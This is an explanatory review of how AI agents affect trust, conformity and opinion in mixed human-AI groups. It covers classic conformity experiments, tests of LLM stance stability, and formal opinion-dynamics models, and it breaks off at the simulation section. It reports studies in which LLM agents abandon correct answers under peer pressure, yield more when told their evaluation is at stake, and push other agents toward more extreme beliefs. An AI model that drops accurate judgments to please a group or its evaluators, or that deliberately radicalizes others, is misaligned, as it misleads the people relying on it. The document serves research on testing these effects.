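# Trust, influence and group opinion when AI agents work alongside people

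## What changes when an AI agent joins a group

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, that acts and speaks over many steps, with some independence, towards a goal. Most people first used such programs in private, asking questions and getting answers. Agents now also take part in online discussions and team work, where several people read what an agent writes and reply to it and to each other. A group with both people and AI agents is a mixed group. Adding an agent can change what each person believes. It can also change how the people treat one another and what they decide together, which psychologists studied in all-human groups long before AI agents existed.

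A small invented case makes the terms easier to follow. A committee of four people has to rate a supplier from 0 to 100. Before the meeting, each of the four privately writes down 40. The fifth participant is an AI agent, which rates the supplier at 80, gives its reasons and stays for the discussion. The chair has told everyone which participant is the agent, a step that researchers call disclosure. (All numbers about this committee are made up.)

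### Tool, mediator or member

The same software could do different jobs for this committee. If one member privately asks it to count the supplier's late deliveries, then judges the answer and decides what to bring to the meeting, it is a tool. If it summarises the four people's views and drafts wording they can all sign, it is a mediator, which shapes what people hear from each other but doesn't rate the supplier. In the example, it puts forward its own rating and defends it, as a member would. An agent that takes part in a group's discussion or work in this way is an AI teammate.

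*“Collaborating” with AI* (2022) makes nearly the same distinction, between technology as a tool, as a medium and as a "counterpart" in a system of work. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 experiments and field studies, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted people and agents as a team when the two pursue shared goals, divide responsibilities and keep coordinating as they work. They excluded studies in which people merely used an AI-supported tool. The boundaries are not sharp in practice, since a mediator's summary that omits one person's objection may influence a committee as much as an open argument would.

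A stance is the position that an agent or a person expresses on a question with more than one defensible answer, such as the agent's rating of 80 for a candidate. An agent's stance may come from its training, its instructions or the documents in front of it, which makes its effect hard to measure. If the agent and the people have read the same glowing references, they may agree without the agent having influenced anyone. Researchers therefore often give the agent a stance at random, called an assigned lean. For example, they might give some committees, chosen at random, an agent that argues for 80 and the rest an agent that argues for 20. With enough committees, a steady gap between the two groups' final ratings must come from the agent. Researchers may also fix the agent's persona, its consistent manner, such as supportive or contrarian, because a friendly argument for 80 may not have the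 same effect as a combative one.

### Evidence and pressure

Someone on the committee might move away from 40 for two reasons. The agent may have noticed something, in which case its 80 is evidence, or it may be uncomfortable to hold out against a confident voice. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave these reasons the names they still have. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", which means going along to fit in or to avoid disapproval. Either can lead to conformity, a move towards the view of a majority.

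Their experiment built on one by the psychologist Solomon Asch. A student sits with several others and says aloud which of three lines matches a fourth, a question with an obvious answer. The others all work for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they give the same wrong answer before the student speaks. *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (Asch, 1951) found that students went along with the group on about a third of those 12 rounds, while about a quarter of students never did. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reported 36.8% wrong answers in a larger series of 123 students. People who judge the lines without a group against them err less than 1% of the time.

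The result has held up reasonably well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 210 people and got an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a pooled analysis of 44 close replications with an average of 25%, so Asch's figure is on the high side. They tested political statements too, which are more relevant to a committee, and 38% of those answers conformed, so group pressure evidently also works on questions with no right answer.

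In Asch's experiments, students gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but larger majorities added little. One truthful ally cut the errors to about a quarter of their usual level. A lone agent that scores a supplier at 80 could still move four people who agree on 40 more than these results suggest, because a supplier's merit is much harder to see than the length of a line, and Deutsch and Gerard found that students yielded more when they had to judge the lines from memory.

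Asch's interviews show why a count of wrong answers cannot distinguish people who took the majority's answer as evidence from people who gave in to pressure. Some of the students who yielded had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others were right. Many others went along even though they suspected that the majority were blindly following others or had been fooled by an optical illusion.

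Deutsch and Gerard separated the two by having 101 students judge the same lines in different situations. Some sat face to face with three of the experimenters' accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and saw lights that supposedly showed the other students' answers. Still others worked behind the same partitions after hearing that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Over 24 misleading rounds, the average student made 7.08 errors in the direction of the group when face to face, 5.92 behind the partition, and 12.47 behind the partition with tickets at stake. Although the prize was for accuracy, it also gave strangers a shared stake in the result. Seven of the fifteen students who played for the tickets mentioned, unprompted, feeling obliged to the others, compared with none in the matching condition without a prize.

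Even behind the partition, students made far more errors than people who judge alone, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed these remaining errors to informational influence rather than pressure. They also found a simple way to reduce errors. When students wrote down their own answer before seeing the others', on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect, errors fell to 1.67 face to face and 1.37 behind the partition. Each condition had only 11 to 15 students, so the exact sizes deserve little weight, but the drop is very large. This is a good reason for the four committee members to have written down their 40s first.

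### Can a machine exert pressure?

Deutsch and Gerard noted in passing that if a trusted measuring instrument contradicts your eyes, you may well change your answer, but that this could "hardly be called a normative influence except in the most indirect sense". On that view, the agent can inform and persuade the committee, but nobody will agree with it just to get along.

In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University gave the first serious reason to doubt this, in work that became known as "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA). A desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. They gave kinder ratings on the same machine, much as people are kinder to an interviewer who asks about his own performance. Reeves and Nass later offered an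 evolutionary explanation, described in Heyselaar's *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023). In their account, people evolved fast, automatic reactions to social cues because, for nearly all of human history, only living creatures, and mostly other humans, behaved socially. Machines that give similar cues trigger the same reactions, even in people who don't believe the machine is a person. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the effects appeared even in users who explicitly denied that computers deserve social treatment.

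How much of this still holds is uncertain. The original comparison had ten students per condition. When Heyselaar repeated it with 132 people, the average rating was 5.7 on both the same machine and the other one. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, but concedes that people today may instead assume that all computers are connected, and so be polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts the failed replication and still expects the effect to hold for chatbots, which are newer and give richer social cues, but does not test this. Agents may also exert less pressure than people do. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that agents often lack the empathy, credibility and authority on which social influence among humans usually rests. The early work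 on computers is a reason to look for normative influence from agents, but does not show that it exists.

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an early experiment in which 56 students ranked twelve items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views with a computer whose ranking differed from the student's own by a fixed pattern, and ranked the items again. Telling students that they and the computer belonged to the "blue team" had no detectable effect. Students who were told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer felt more like part of a team, thought better of the computer's information (which was identical in all conditions) and moved their rankings closer to the computer's. The shared stake had roughly the same effect as the theatre tickets in 1955. This does not show that the students felt pressure, because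 they also rated the information more highly and may simply have taken it as better evidence.

If a label has so little effect, an organisation that announces that its agent is "just a tool" or "a new colleague" has settled less than it may think. RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?* (2026) summarises a related argument that ten researchers made at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026. They argue that the choice between "tool" and "teammate" combines three separate questions: what a system can do, how people experience it, and what role and responsibilities it should have. The committee's agent might analyse bids as well as any member, and the members might come to treat it as a colleague, but neither would make it answerable for a bad contract. The argument is conceptual and comes with no new data, but it implies that evidence of people treating an agent as a teammate shows only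 how they experience it, not whether it should have a vote.

### Trust and reliance

Trust here means a person's belief that an agent will be right or helpful when it matters. Reliance is what the person does with the agent's advice, whatever they say they believe. Nass and colleagues measured something close to each. Their questionnaire covered trust in the computer's information, among other things, and they separately recorded how close each final ranking came to the computer's. The two rose together in their experiment but may not do so elsewhere. All of Asch's yielding students underestimated how often they had gone along with the group, which is a strong reason to doubt people's own accounts of how much they were influenced.

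On the committee, one member might call the agent unreliable and then raise a supplier's score from 40 to 60, while another praises the agent and stays at 40. Whether either member made a mistake depends on the score the supplier deserves. If it deserves a 40, the member who moved to 60 has shown overreliance, which means following an agent when it is wrong. If it deserves an 80, the member who stayed at 40 has shown underreliance, which means rejecting an agent when it is right. Trust calibration is the match between how far people trust or rely on an agent and how reliable it is on the case at hand. More trust is therefore not a sensible goal in itself, and the simplest measure of reliance, which compares answers before and after the advice, should be read alongside a record of who was right.

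### One person, the people together, the group's opinion

Researchers were putting much simpler machines into human groups before language models could argue well. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), 4,000 people played a colouring game in networks of 20 positions. Each player had to choose a different colour from every neighbour. Some networks included three bots, which normally picked a colour that was rare among their neighbours but sometimes chose at random. With bots in central positions that chose at random 10% of the time, 85% of networks solved the puzzle in time, against 67% of all-human ones, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103, according to a summary from Northwestern University. Bots with no randomness, or with 30%, did not help. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational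 dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 51 groups of three people and a small robot played a railway-building game. In groups whose robot made vulnerable remarks after each round, people talked about twice as much as in groups whose robot made neutral remarks or stayed silent, and most of the extra talk was between the humans. These experiments show that a machine can change what happens between people, but they provide little evidence about persuasion because neither the bots nor the robot had an opinion to defend.

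An AI agent can affect a group at three levels. The first is an individual's judgment. If the agent's rating is 80 and a member goes from 40 to 50, that member has moved a quarter of the way to the agent's rating. The second is relations among the people, such as who speaks to whom and who backs whom up. Spillover is an effect of the agent on how the people speak to, think with or regard one another. The third is the group's opinion, which includes the rating the committee reports and the group's consensus strength, or how similar the members' final positions are.

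Two committees can match on some of these measures and differ on others. Suppose all four people in one committee move from 40 to 50, while in another, two move from 40 to 60 and two stay at 40. In both cases the average person has moved 10 points and the people's average is 50, but the first committee is unanimous and the second has a 20-point split that did not exist before the agent spoke. The committee's average also depends on whether the agent's own rating counts. If its rating of 80 is included, the average is 48 before anyone has changed their mind.

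A good result at one level can hide a bad one elsewhere for the same reason. Suppose the supplier turns out to deserve a rating of 60. Four people who moved from 40 to 50 have halved their error, and a trial that recorded only individual ratings would count the agent as a success. It would miss that one member knew about a lawsuit against the supplier and never mentioned it, because the four spent the meeting questioning the agent. It would also miss the risk that the agent is wrong about the next supplier and all four follow it. Their errors would then be in the same direction, so averaging their ratings would not cancel them. Research so far has focused more on individuals. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the field's findings about how individuals respond to AI as valuable, but finds no comparable long-term work on whole populations.

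*The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* (2020) reports a trade-off in teams of two insiders, one outsider and a robot. When the robot gave the outsider verbal support, the outsider contributed more to the conversation, as intended. But the two insiders gave the outsider fewer of the small responses that show a listener is following. Counting only the outsider's remarks would have missed this second effect.

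## Finding out what stance an agent holds and what moves it

Suppose a committee's agent rates a supplier at 80. Before the agent joins the meeting, the committee should find out whether it would give the same rating tomorrow, or to a colleague who words the question differently, and how far the rating would drop after four people argue for 40. If the rating depends on the wording, it will reflect how the chair phrased the question but look like an independent fifth opinion. If the agent gives way immediately, it only adds a vote for what the others already think.

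### Where a stance comes from

An agent has leanings before anyone gives it instructions. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to the knowledge, associations and preferences that a model acquires in training, some of which a persona then brings out. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) estimated the leanings of nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Models from different companies often favoured the same side, and this tendency was stronger among models from the same family.

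Instructions can also shift an agent's stance. An operator can tell the agent to argue for 80, as researchers do when they assign a lean, or can shift its stance by accident with a line such as "you are a cautious procurement officer".

Text that builds up in an agent's context can also change its stance. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in belief as a change in a model's answers or actions between an empty context and one that has filled with text. The definition covers both text from another agent trying to persuade the model and text the model reads while doing a task. An agent that has just read twenty of the supplier's brochures may therefore rate the supplier differently than it did in a test the day before, even if nobody has tried to persuade it.

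To separate these sources, a tester has to change one at a time, asking for a rating without the instructions, then with them, and then after a discussion.

### Asking the same question many ways

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the easiest way to test whether a stance is stable is to ask again. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge the persuasiveness of arguments in three separate runs. For seven of them, any two runs agreed at least 86% of the time. The eighth, MiniMax-M2.5, gave the same answer in all three runs only 58.5% of the time.

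Rewording is a harder test. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews experiments with political questionnaires in which a paraphrase with the same meaning sometimes flipped a model's answer. Larger models were steadier, but they still had trouble reversing their answers when an edit reversed the meaning of a statement. For the committee, a tester could ask how good the supplier is and then how risky it is. An agent that answers 80 to both probably tends to give high numbers.

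*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) offers two measures that suit questions with no agreed right answer. One is how often the answer to the original wording differs from the most common answer across paraphrases. The other is the share of questions on which the paraphrases produce at least two different answers.

The form of the answer also affects the result. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that putting questions in yes/no form changed models' answers across tasks, models and languages. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, got significantly different results from the same social survey depending on whether the model reasoned before answering and on how the software selected its words. *GYROval* (2026) reports that models that look consistent on a questionnaire are less consistent on everyday queries, perhaps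 because the questionnaire's wording reveals what it measures. A tester should therefore question the agent in the form it will encounter at work. For the committee, that means asking for a rating with reasons in the middle of a meeting transcript.

### Thirty residents and an incinerator

None of this shows how arguments affect an agent. Testing that requires arguments on both sides and a baseline with no discussion. *Beyond Preset Identities* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with both. It used Computational Multi-Agent Society Experiments (CMASE), a software framework that gives agents a shared place, memories and a record of who said what to whom. Thirty simulated residents of a town discussed whether to build a waste incinerator. Each resident was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, playing a character with a name, an age and an education. The results describe how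 GPT-4o behaves in these roles, which may differ from how people would behave.

Stances run from 1 (economic growth) to 7 (environmental protection). Ten residents start as economic supporters at 1, ten as neutrals at 4 and ten as environmental advocates at 7. In four of the seven conditions, a newcomer makes statements to them throughout the discussion. The statements are either environmental or economic, and either rational (facts and logic) or emotional (fear, empathy, threatened livelihoods). In the other three, the residents have no discussion, talk only among themselves, or receive the emotional economic statements outside the community. Each condition ran ten times.

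Zhang and colleagues computed three scores from each resident's final stance and its trust in the newcomer, also from 1 to 7:

- **Drift of neutral agents** ("Discursive Value Bias") is the average final stance of the agents that started at 4, minus 4. A positive score means they moved to the environmental side.
- **Mean departure** ("Persuasion Sensitivity") is the average distance between final and preset stance over all agents, whatever the direction.
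- **Low-trust shifts** ("Low-Trust Stance-Shift rate") is the percentage of agents that moved by at least one point and rated their trust at 3 or less.

Five invented agents, which have all heard the emotional economic appeals, show how the scores work:

| Invented agent | Preset | Final | Trust | Distance moved | Low-trust shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Ben | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 | no |
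| Cem | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | no |
| Dia | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | no |
| Eva | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | yes |

The two neutrals, Cem and Dia, average 4.5, so their drift is +0.5. The five distances add up to 4, so the mean departure is 0.8. Two of the five made a low-trust shift, which gives 40%. Eva counts towards that 40% even though she moved away from the economic argument she had just heard, so neither the mean departure nor the low-trust percentage measures persuasion on its own.

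The real averages were as follows:

| Condition | Drift of neutrals | Mean departure | Low-trust shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.0% |
| Residents talk, no newcomer | 0.66 | 0.97 | 4.0% |
| Emotional economic, outside the community | 0.42 | 0.66 | 7.0% |
| Emotional economic | 0.19 | 1.11 | 17.3% |
| Rational economic | 0.28 | 0.91 | 3.7% |
| Emotional environmental | 1.32 | 1.20 | 4.3% |
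| Rational environmental | 1.70 | 1.30 | 0.0% |

The neutral agents ended up on the environmental side in every condition, including the one with no discussion. Economic arguments reduced this drift but never reversed it. Without the no-discussion baseline, a tester would credit the rational environmental argument with moving the neutrals by 1.70 points, although they move 0.69 points without hearing any argument. The tester would also overestimate the effect of discussion from the largest mean departure from the agents' presets, which was 1.30, because the mean departure was already 0.84 for agents that heard nobody.

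Emotional economic appeals produced the most low-trust shifts, 17.3%, or about five residents in thirty, though the rate varied between runs (a standard deviation of 11.2 points). The same statements produced only 7.0% outside the community, so the setting evidently mattered. The design can't separate the effect of what the other residents said from the effect of the longer context each agent built up.

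To examine these shifts, Zhang and colleagues read a separate set of interviews with thirty GPT-4o residents who had heard the emotional economic appeals. Eleven had made a low-trust shift, three of them away from the economic argument. The other eight were environmental advocates whose stance went from 7 to 6, who acknowledged an economic concern and who gave the newcomer a trust rating of 3. One of them, Chelsea Warnes, accepted the need for jobs but still put the environment first and criticised the newcomer's "confrontational tone". Zhang and colleagues call this selective stance accommodation, meaning that the agent concedes part of the opposing case but stays on its own side.

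That reading fits the answers, but some of the shifts could have a simpler cause. An agent that starts at 7 can only move down. The figures imply that, in the condition with no discussion, agents with presets of 1 or 7 ended up as much as 0.9 points from them on average, necessarily towards the middle. Some advocates might have answered 6, and added a polite remark about jobs, even if they had heard no argument. The interviews cover only conditions with a newcomer, so they can't be used to check this.

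Other models behaved differently in the same roles. Across the four kinds of argument, the mean departure was 0.13 to 0.20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.95 to 2.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure comes from one set of interviews. Llama's figure hardly changes with the argument, which suggests that the model was drifting from its presets rather than responding to the arguments. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to how another will behave, and GPT-4o is now far behind the best models.

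### How agents bend to other agents

In the incinerator experiment one newcomer argued, but researchers have also tested what happens when several participants disagree with a model without arguing, much as Asch did with students. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, January 2025), an early benchmark, tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions, each model in a group with six other agents. When the six gave the same wrong answer, the largest models of five families abandoned an average of 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone. The average rose to 31.3% when the six had been right in earlier rounds. Small models did much worse. Qwen2-7B gave up 95.3% of its correct answers, compared with 28.9% for the larger Qwen2-72B.

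**Who the others are.** In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 17.4% when the prompt described the peers as AI assistants like the model itself, and 11.8% when it described them as human. The difference between the human label and no label was not statistically significant. Meaningless labels had a larger effect. Models assigned to "Group Blue" in the prompt followed a blue majority 16.4% of the time and a green majority 4.2% of the time.

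Asch found that people err much less when one other person gives the right answer, but this did not help the models. A correct ally from the majority's own group made no difference, and conformity rose to 21.4% when the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally to the other one. When the models were told to reason step by step, their conformity to an unlabelled majority fell by half, to 6.7%, and most of the effects of the labels disappeared. This is a reason for the committee to let the agent reason before it replies and to leave team names out of its instructions.

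Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, reminded models of their previous yes or no and told them what share of their peers had answered the opposite. As that share rose, the models' answers followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then switching suddenly. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched when only a minority did. Moving a model from yes to no also took a different amount of pressure than moving it from no to yes. A tester should therefore try every split the committee could produce, with the agent starting from a high rating and from a low one.

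The evidence conflicts on how group size affects a majority's influence. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which models followed a given majority less closely as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues found that the majority's influence held steady or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, but results from groups that large are weak evidence about a committee of five.

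In longer discussions, agents may keep very little of their original view. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted a standard model of opinion change to 20 rounds of group discussion. On a scale where 1 means an agent's starting opinion has no weight relative to its peers' opinions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.82 and Mistral Large 0.98.

**Evidence or pressure.** Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between informational and normative influence also applies here. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a meeting of 20 should display a banana or an apple, a question with no right answer. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that a few other participants preferred the alternative. Four of six models switched more often when the prompt added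 that everyone would see who voted for what than when the vote was anonymous. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named vote but switched much more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect its later evaluation. Most of the models also switched more when the others had seen the room and so knew more about it, which is informational influence.

These models learned from text in which people give in when others are watching, so a prompt that describes such a scene may be enough to make them give in too, even if they feel no discomfort. A committee chair who tells the agent that the members will grade its performance may therefore make it more agreeable but less useful.

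**Conversations that strengthen an existing belief.** Agents can also become more extreme in conversation with a single partner. Seckin and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, play characters based on the profiles of 3,309 survey respondents, while a second agent tried to strengthen one of each character's beliefs over 30 turns. The characters then rated the belief as more important, committed more time and money to it and were more accepting of violence than after neutral conversations on the same topic. The effect was larger for beliefs that already mattered to the character than for trivial ones, and related beliefs shifted too. An agent that mirrors its user's opinions may therefore be easiest to push in the direction it already leans.

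### Populations that settle on what their members disfavour

When agents respond to each other, small tendencies can build up. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which randomly chosen pairs of agents earn points for picking the same word out of two. Each agent remembers its recent rounds, and nobody tells the group to agree, but nearly every group ends up using one word. With the pair "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", while groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", individual agents from four models had nearly identical preferences, yet groups settled on "her" for two of the models and "his" for the other two. Testing a single agent would not have predicted these results. Because the game rewards matching, it is better evidence of how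 conventions form than of how opinions form.

De Marzo and colleagues removed the reward. In a population of 50 copies of one model, a randomly chosen agent sees a list of what all the others support and picks one of two opinions, and this repeats many times. The balance of opinion, *m*, is the number of agents for A minus the number for B, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 (all for B) to 1 (all for A). For almost every model and topic, the probability that an agent picks A followed the same curve:

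P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own lean, which is positive if the model favours A. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours and with an outside field.

In an invented case with β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group picks A 60% of the time. If 90% of the group supports B, so that m = −0.8, the agent picks A only 6% of the time. That is below the current 10% support for A, so support for A falls further, and the group settles with more than 95% for B although every member leans slightly towards A. With a stronger lean of h = 0.3, the agent would pick A 12% of the time, and support for A would grow until A had the majority. In general, a group can get stuck on the side its members lean against only if β is above 1 and the lean is smaller than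 a limit that depends on β, about 0.27 when β = 2.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Simulations that started with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side largely matched the equation's predictions. Temporary pressure can also have a lasting effect. On one topic, De Marzo and colleagues took a population of 50 agents, added 35 that never changed their opinion, and later removed those 35. The original 50 kept the opinion they had been pushed towards. On some topics, a group of stubborn agents less than a tenth the size of the population would be enough to produce this effect.

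These agents had little basis for resisting the group, because the prompt gave them almost nothing except a list of other agents' opinions. It contained no arguments and did not tell an agent what it had chosen before. The lean h also comes from answers given in groups, so it may differ from what the model would choose alone.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents judge the lyrics of 48 new songs. For each of 13 models, they ran one population of agents that chose songs independently and 16 populations that saw how many recommendations each song already had. Recommendations shifted away from the independent choices when agents could see the counts. For nearly all models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent population did. The shift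 in recommendations was four to nine times as large as in a famous experiment with people, but the comparison is rough because those people listened to different songs.

Findings conflict on whether better models conform less to the majority. Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in models with higher scores on a general capability index, and Weng and colleagues found that larger models were more independent. But De Marzo and colleagues found that the majority had a stronger pull on larger models. Reasoning may explain part of the conflict. De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or to its minimum in models that offered it, while the models that herded least on the songs were mostly reasoning models. Soffer and colleagues also halved conformity by prompting models to reason.

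### When an output deserves to be called a stance

A single rating of 80 is a stance in the weakest sense. Saying that the agent *holds* a stance also implies that it would still give an 80 if irrelevant details changed.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) shows how hard it can be to establish an agent's stance. YS told 16 of 20 agents in their prompts that they privately opposed a policy, and the agents confirmed this when asked in private. In the group discussion, between 64% and 94% of them, depending on the model, failed to voice opposition. YS had also told them to fit in and hinted that most others supported the policy, but 52% to 92% still conformed after both lines were removed. YS counted neutral remarks as conforming, so some of the agents counted did not voice support. It is unclear whether the agents "really" opposed the policy, since their private belief was itself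 a line in the prompt. A committee hears only what agents say in the discussion, so their public stance is the one to test.

Prompts can also reveal an experiment's purpose to the model. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies updated in September 2026, found that 50.6% of prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance. The auditors also showed the studies' instructions to six recent models. For about 84% of the studies of conformity and peer influence that they could check, at least half of the models worked out what the study was testing. A model that recognises Asch's experiment may simply reproduce the textbook result. Recall can't fully explain the findings, though, because the models that Soffer and colleagues tested departed from the textbook result when a correct ally spoke up. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent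 to data leakage"* (2025) similarly argues that models in the word-matching game were not just replaying a known result, because they changed course when a committed minority pushed for another word.

An instruction behind a stance does not disqualify it. An assigned lean comes entirely from the prompt and can still be steady enough for an experiment. What counts against a stance is sensitivity to things that should make no difference, such as a paraphrase or a coloured label. Complete rigidity is no better, because a rating that ignores new evidence is useless to a committee. Two invented agents show the difference:

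| What the tester does | Agent 1 rates | Agent 2 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Asks 20 times | 78 to 83 | 60 to 90 |
| Rewords the question | 79 | 62 |
| Reports that four people said 40, without reasons | 75 | 45 |
| Adds proof of a serious lawsuit | 55 | 44 |

Agent 1 holds a stance and revises it for a reason. Agent 2's 80 was mostly an effect of how someone asked.

By this standard, the environmental lean of the GPT-4o residents can reasonably be called a stance, since it appeared in all seven conditions and survived arguments against it. But Zhang and colleagues put environmental protection at the high end of the scale, so a habit of answering with high numbers would look the same. Only a run with the scale reversed could distinguish the two, and that check is still missing.

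## Simulating the mixed group before people are involved

Testing an agent on its own shows how it behaves, but not how four people will respond to its rating of 80. Only a trial with people can show that, and a trial needs many groups for each condition. Before paying for a trial, an organisation can work out a prediction on paper or run a simulation in which language models play the people.

### What averaging predicts

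Formal models of opinion give each person a number and a rule for revising it after hearing the others. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, survey the main ones. In the DeGroot model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's rating after t rounds of discussion, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1.

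The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds an anchor. Each person's next opinion is partly that weighted average and partly the opinion they started with:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

The number λᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how open person i is to influence. Someone with λ = 1 follows the DeGroot rule, and someone with λ = 0 never changes their opinion.

Suppose the committee's agent never moves from 80. Each of the four people gives weight *a* to the agent, weight *b* to their own first rating of 40, and the rest to the current average of the four people. Because all four start at 40 and follow the same rule, they always share one rating, x:

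x(t + 1) = 80a + 40b + (1 − a − b) x(t)

They stop moving when the next rating equals the current one. Writing x for both and collecting the terms gives (a + b)x = 80a + 40b, so they settle at

x = (80a + 40b) / (a + b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the result is 20/0.4 = 50. A second agent that argues for 80 with the same weight of 0.1 raises it to 28/0.5 = 56. If people have no anchor (b = 0), they end at 80.

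The final opinions depend on the agent's weight relative to the anchor's. The weight that people give to each other affects only how quickly they reach those opinions. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the general result that, in a connected group with some stubbornness, opinions settle and each final opinion is a weighted average of the opening ones. Here the agent's 80 counts for a quarter and the first rating of 40 for three quarters.

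The result of 80 needs two assumptions, that the agent never moves and that people keep no hold on their first view. Given both, even an agent with a weight of 0.01 would eventually bring everyone to 80. Changing the assumptions changes the prediction a great deal (all these numbers are invented):

| Assumption | People settle at |
|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 0.3 | 50 |
| The same, with two agents | 56 |
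| The same, with one agent that also counts in the group average | 57 |
| a = 0.1, no anchor | 80 |
| No anchor, but the agent gives the people's average a weight of 0.1 | 60 |
| People ignore any rating more than 30 points from their own | 40 |

The last row uses a rule from the Hegselmann–Krause model, in which people average only the opinions that are close enough to theirs. The agent's rating of 80 is 40 points away, so nobody includes it. Among the other rows, removing the anchor makes the largest difference. It adds 30 points, while a second agent adds only 6. A fixed rating of 80 is reasonable for an agent with an assigned lean, but less reasonable for an ordinary agent, since agents often yield to others in discussion.

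The anchor is also hard to measure in a short meeting. After one round, the people are at 44 whether b is 0.3 or 0. After three rounds, they are at 47.8 with the anchor and 50.8 without it. It would be hard to distinguish the two committees in a trial that stopped there, even though the first is heading for 50 and the second for 80.

Anchors also preserve disagreement. If the four people start at 20, 40, 40 and 60, with the same weights as before, they settle at 44, 50, 50 and 56. Their average is still 50, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 40 points to 12, whereas without an anchor it disappears.

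*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar contrast in populations of language models. Each of the four models it tested distorted the strength of opinions in its own way, for example by amplifying negative ones. In populations without an anchor, the distortion built up into a confident but wrong consensus, while anchored populations stayed close to where they should have been. But an anchor may not help when the AI instead rewrites some of the messages people send. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) modelled a network like this and found that the long-run average opinion moved further towards the AI's bias when people let go of their first opinions more slowly.

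The formulas don't establish what *a* and *b* are for real people, or whether people average at all. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted a DeGroot model to discussions among groups of four. The standard deviation of publicly stated opinions, on a six-point scale, fell by 0.08 in the human groups and by 0.37 in the fitted model. They report that the model did well on their measure of convergence error, so it may have fitted private opinions better. The formulas are most useful for showing which quantity a trial has to measure.

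### Language models in the people's seats

In the formulas, a brilliant argument for 80 has the same effect as the number 80 alone. A simulation with language models can include the arguments, but setting it up takes many more decisions.

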